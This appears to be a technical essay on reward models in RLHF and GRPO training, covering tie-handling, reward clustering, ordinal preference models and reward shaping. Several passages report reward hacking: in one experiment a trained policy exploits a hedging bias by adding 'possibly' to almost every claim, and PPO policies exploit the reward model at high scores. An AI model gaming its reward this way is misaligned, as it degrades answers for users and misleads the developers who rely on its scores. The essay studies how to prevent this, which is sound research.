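With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM separates the right answer from the wrong one in 7 of the 12 pairs that contain both, for a discriminative ability of 58%. It ties 3 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers, for a specificity of 19%. An early Skywork model has a higher discriminative ability, 83%, but the paper reports its specificity as only 25%.

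Some people might prefer a singles champion. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, interpretation or bias. That preference gives no reason to rank Strýcová and Hsieh differently, because they won the same doubles final as partners. The Skywork model gave Strýcová a reward of −1.7 and Hsieh −8.2.

### Perfect ranking with no ties

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be badly oversensitive. Suppose each response has a true quality $u$, a whole number, and the reward is

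$$r = s\,u + d + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the reward for one extra grade of quality, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ covers everything else that affects the score, such as style. As long as $\eta$ stays between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, it can never lift a worse response above a better one.

With $s = 10$, $d = 0$ and two grades, bad (0) and good (1), bad answers score between −5 and 5, and good ones between 5 and 15. If a group contains two good answers scoring 14 and 6 and a bad one scoring 4, their GRPO advantages are 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, so training makes the second good answer less likely even though the reward model ranked it correctly. If the rewards were 1, 1 and 0, the advantages would be 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The policy can also learn to exploit $\eta$, because $\eta$ responds consistently to features such as style and does not average out as random noise would.

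If $\eta$ is equally likely to take any value in its range, and we measure $\epsilon$ in units of $s$, then for neighbouring grades

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1-(1-\epsilon)^2.$$

The average of $D$ and specificity is highest, at $5/6$, when $\epsilon = 2/3$, where $D = 7/9$ and specificity is $8/9$. A stepped reward that gives 0 below the midpoint between the grades and 1 above it scores 100% on both measures.

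The 5/6 limit holds only if there are two grades, the noise has the same spread in each and fills its whole allowed range, and somebody knows where to put the threshold. If $\eta$ stayed within $s/4$ of zero, equally good responses would differ by at most half a step and unequal ones by at least half a step, so a tolerance of half a step would work as well as the stepped reward. But GRPO applies no tolerance, so even this smaller noise would affect training.

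Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a stepped reward has the higher average accuracy across unequal and equally good pairs when the noise follows a bell curve, but with such noise the steps also hide some real differences. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a step, the original reward ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly, while the stepped reward ranks only 71% correctly and ties most of the rest. The stepped reward also ties 73% of equally good pairs, so its average is 72%, compared with at most 68% for the original reward at any tolerance. This average treats a missed improvement and a false difference as equally bad, which a developer might not accept.

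### Clustering the scores

In practice nobody knows the thresholds. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of responses, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score every response in the group.
2. Score each one four more times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's activations. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the model is.
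3. Treat each score as a bell curve with that spread, and calculate for every pair the probability that the two true scores lie within $\Delta$ of each other.
4. Merge responses into clusters, keeping that probability above a limit $p^*$ for every pair in a cluster.
5. Replace each reward with the rank of its cluster, counting up from the lowest.

For the Skywork models, they chose $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$ using 13 handwritten prompts. Suppose three responses score 20, 14 and 7, each with a spread of 3. The top two are within 10 points of each other with probability 0.83, so they form a cluster. For the lower two, the probability is 0.76, which is below 0.8, so the third response is left out. The new rewards are therefore 1, 1 and 0.

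If the third response scores 10 instead of 7, the 14 and the 10 become the closest pair and merge first, and the 20 is too far from the 10 to join them. The rewards are then 1, 0 and 0. The response that scored 14 now shares the bottom reward instead of the top one, only because it was compared with a different third response. Tversky found that people's similarity judgments depend on the alternatives in much the same way, but this is an awkward property for a reward.

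Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between clusters. A cluster ranks one step above the one below it whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

### Results on reward models

The researchers tested four reward models on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, which has questions with several right answers. They counted all right answers to a question as equally good, and all wrong ones as equally bad. For each prompt, they set the tolerance to a tenth of the spread of rewards.

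| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Clustering raised specificity for every model, but GRM lost more than 14 points of discriminative ability. The gain for Skywork V1 may also be smaller than it looks, because a separate test of the number of dropout samples, which included the default of four, gave a specificity of only 43.6%. Taking more samples hardly changed the results.

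The benchmark's own scoring is less favourable to clustering. Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. They don't require right answers to tie, but they want training to push harder towards correctness than towards one favoured correct answer, because favouring one would reduce variety. After clustering, the share of prompts that passed the first check fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. A single tie between a right and a wrong answer is enough to fail this check. The share passing the second check rose for three of the four models.

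### Results on policies

In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Most training pairs contained one response that followed precise instructions and one that didn't. The other 10% or 20% contained two equally correct responses, one hedged with words such as "possibly" and one confident, with the hedged one labelled as better.

With the 20% mixture, a policy trained on the original rewards first improved at the task, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging words. When asked a riddle whose answer is a casino, it eventually added "possibly" to almost every claim. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged much less and kept its skill at the task. Clipping extreme rewards worked well with the 10% mixture but very badly with the 20% one. The set-up favours clustering because the researchers made the flaw weaker than the main preference,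 as their theory assumes. Still, the experiment shows that removing small reward differences can stop a policy from exploiting them.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real conversations, using each of the four reward models with two strengths of KL penalty. They tested each policy on instruction-following and two sets of mathematics problems, which gave 24 comparisons between original and clustered rewards. Clustering gave significantly better results in 10 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. A difference counted as significant if the ranges within one standard deviation of each average, calculated over three runs, did not overlap.

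The table shows accuracy on MATH, the harder of the two mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, original | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, original | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
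| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The results described as "none significantly worse" include a drop from 51.6% to 33.4% for Skywork V2. One of the three clustered runs failed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. This failure made the standard deviation so large that the drop was not significant. The same fault affected the clustered ArmoRM policy under the weak penalty and some policies trained on original rewards.

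Clustering helped most where the original rewards had made the policy worse. Training on GRM's rewards with a weak penalty lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 47.2% to 39.5%, and clustering recovered most of that loss. With Skywork V1, the best reward model, clustering raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

Ten improvements and no significant losses are unlikely to be luck, even though the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of set-ups. But all 24 used the same base model and GRPO with its usual division. Skipping the division also helps with noisy rewards and doesn't slow training, whereas clustering made training about 15% slower. These comparisons don't show whether clustering would still help if the division were skipped.

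### A step is also a jump

A stepped reward is constant within each step and jumps at each threshold. If two nearly identical responses at distance 0.01 fall on either side of a threshold, their rewards differ by a full step. The ratio of reward difference to distance is then at least 100, which is very unsmooth by the Lipschitz condition.

With GRPO, a jump in the reward becomes a jump in the advantages used to train the policy. Suppose four responses score 0, 9.9, 10.1 and 20. The middle two get advantages of −0.01 and 0.01. With a threshold at 10, the rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the same two responses get −1 and 1. In a group of two, steps can't widen the gap between the advantages, because any difference in the original rewards already produces −1 and 1.

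Whether the flat parts make up for the jumps depends on where the thresholds fall. Suppose two paraphrases differ by 0.2 points, and a developer rounds all rewards to steps 2 points wide, with thresholds in arbitrary places. The paraphrases then get rewards 2 points apart 10% of the time and the same reward the other 90%. The average difference is still 0.2 points, so rounding alone gains nothing on average, and the average squared difference is ten times larger. Rounding helps when the thresholds fall in a gap between good answers and bad ones, where few responses score. Clustering is meant to find such gaps, but there are none if the scores are spread evenly.

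The conflict also depends on how people's judgments define distance. If they put equally good answers at distance zero, a stepped reward with the right thresholds meets the Lipschitz condition, while a continuous reward that gives those answers different scores violates it. This works only if quality comes in separate grades, as Viswanathan and colleagues assume. The stepped reward fails in the earlier example of a long answer that shrinks one word at a time, because at some point two neighbouring versions must fall into different grades even though people find them equally good.

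### Learning from "about equal"

Ordinal reward models put the thresholds on the *difference* between two rewards instead of on the rewards themselves. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train them on comparisons with seven labels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". If $\Delta r$ is the reward difference and the band for "about equal" runs from $-\zeta$ to $\zeta$, the probability of that label is

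$$\sigma(\zeta - \Delta r) - \sigma(-\zeta - \Delta r).$$

With $\zeta = 1$, the probability of an "about equal" label is 46% when the two rewards are equal and 22% when they differ by two points. Training fits $\zeta$ together with the rewards. An "about equal" label pulls the two rewards closer together.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe these models as structurally identical to discretised ones, but the rewards remain continuous. Continuous rewards suit the shrinking answer better because versions scoring 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 can each be about equal to the next, even though the first and last are not. However, equally good answers still rarely get exactly the same reward, and GRPO can magnify the remaining differences.

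Ordinary preference data can't record indifference. Suppose half the judges prefer the first answer, a tenth prefer the second and the rest see no difference. If the indifferent judges have to choose and do so at random, the split is 70% to 30%. A pair on which judges firmly disagree could produce the same split, and a reward model would learn the same gap for both. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that leaving out the tie option makes the learned reward an inaccurate measure of preference strength.

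The best version of Afsharrad and colleagues' method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons with other ways of using graded labels. It made 35% fewer ranking errors on RewardBench than a standard Bradley–Terry model, and the average margin of its errors was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the standard model. The smaller margin is hard to interpret because the method also penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all the rewards on a smaller scale. GRPO would undo any part of the improvement that comes from the smaller scale.

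They also fitted thresholds to reward models that were already trained. The best of these predicted the exact label for 16% of held-out pairs, compared with 30% when the model learned rewards and thresholds together. This suggests that it is hard to recover information about ties after training, as clustering tries to do. *ResponseRank* (2025) also reports that training on the strength of preferences improved results on the Ties questions. Neither result shows how a policy trained on such rewards would behave.

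### Where tiny changes in reward change the best policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy changes when the reward does. If two answers tie for the highest reward, a policy that only maximises reward may choose either or mix them. Raising one answer's reward by 0.001 makes it the only best choice. If the policy had split its choices evenly among $m$ tied answers, such an increase moves a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to the answer with the higher reward. With ten tied answers, that is 90%, however small the increase.

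Smoothness across *inputs* doesn't prevent this. The rewards for two answers can differ by a thousandth of a point, well within any reasonable smoothness limit, and the best policy will still give the one with the higher reward.

Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness in the policy, prevents tiny changes in reward from causing large changes in the policy. For a single choice, if no reward changes by more than $\delta$ and the bonus for randomness has weight $\alpha$, at most $\delta/(2\alpha)$ of the probability moves. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is half a percentage point. However, the added randomness means the policy sometimes gives worse answers. The KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective works similarly. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.001, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the higher-reward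 answer becomes only 1% more likely than the other.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tiny difference in reward can again change the policy abruptly. If a prompt has only two possible answers, any gap between their rewards produces the same advantages, so training has the same target policy whether the gap is 0.001 or 1. The KL penalty keeps the policy at its original mixture of the two answers only if their rewards are exactly equal.

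Exact ties are also risky, because any other small reward can break them. Xu recommends using this deliberately, for example by adding a small length penalty so that the policy chooses the shortest of several correct answers. But if every response in a GRPO group is correct, that penalty becomes the entire training signal. Without it, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the group, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) observes.

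### When to use steps and when to use a slope

Stepped rewards should do better when answers fall into a few clear grades, the reward model's scores have gaps between those grades, and the algorithm divides rewards by their spread. Factual questions with several right answers meet the first two conditions. Stepped rewards also help against a weak bias, such as a bonus for hedging, as long as the bonus is too small to move a response over a threshold.

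A smooth reward should do better when quality varies by degrees, as in essays or partly finished programs, because a stepped reward would give the policy no signal for most improvements. The algorithm then needs to skip the division to preserve the size of reward differences.

Smooth rewards can still limit what a policy gains from very high scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) replaces the reward with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. A response one point above the reference gets 0.73, and going from five points above to six adds only 0.004. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so this change also reduces the reward's Lipschitz constant at least fourfold. In the paper's PPO experiments, the policy began to exploit the reward model under ordinary training once scores passed about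 6. With the reshaped reward, scores stayed below that level and the policy's win rate held up over two passes through the data.

That benefit depends on PPO using the reshaped rewards without rescaling them. If four responses score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 points above the reference, their highest and lowest reshaped rewards differ by less than 0.002. GRPO would still turn these rewards into advantages ranging from −1.38 to 1.30.
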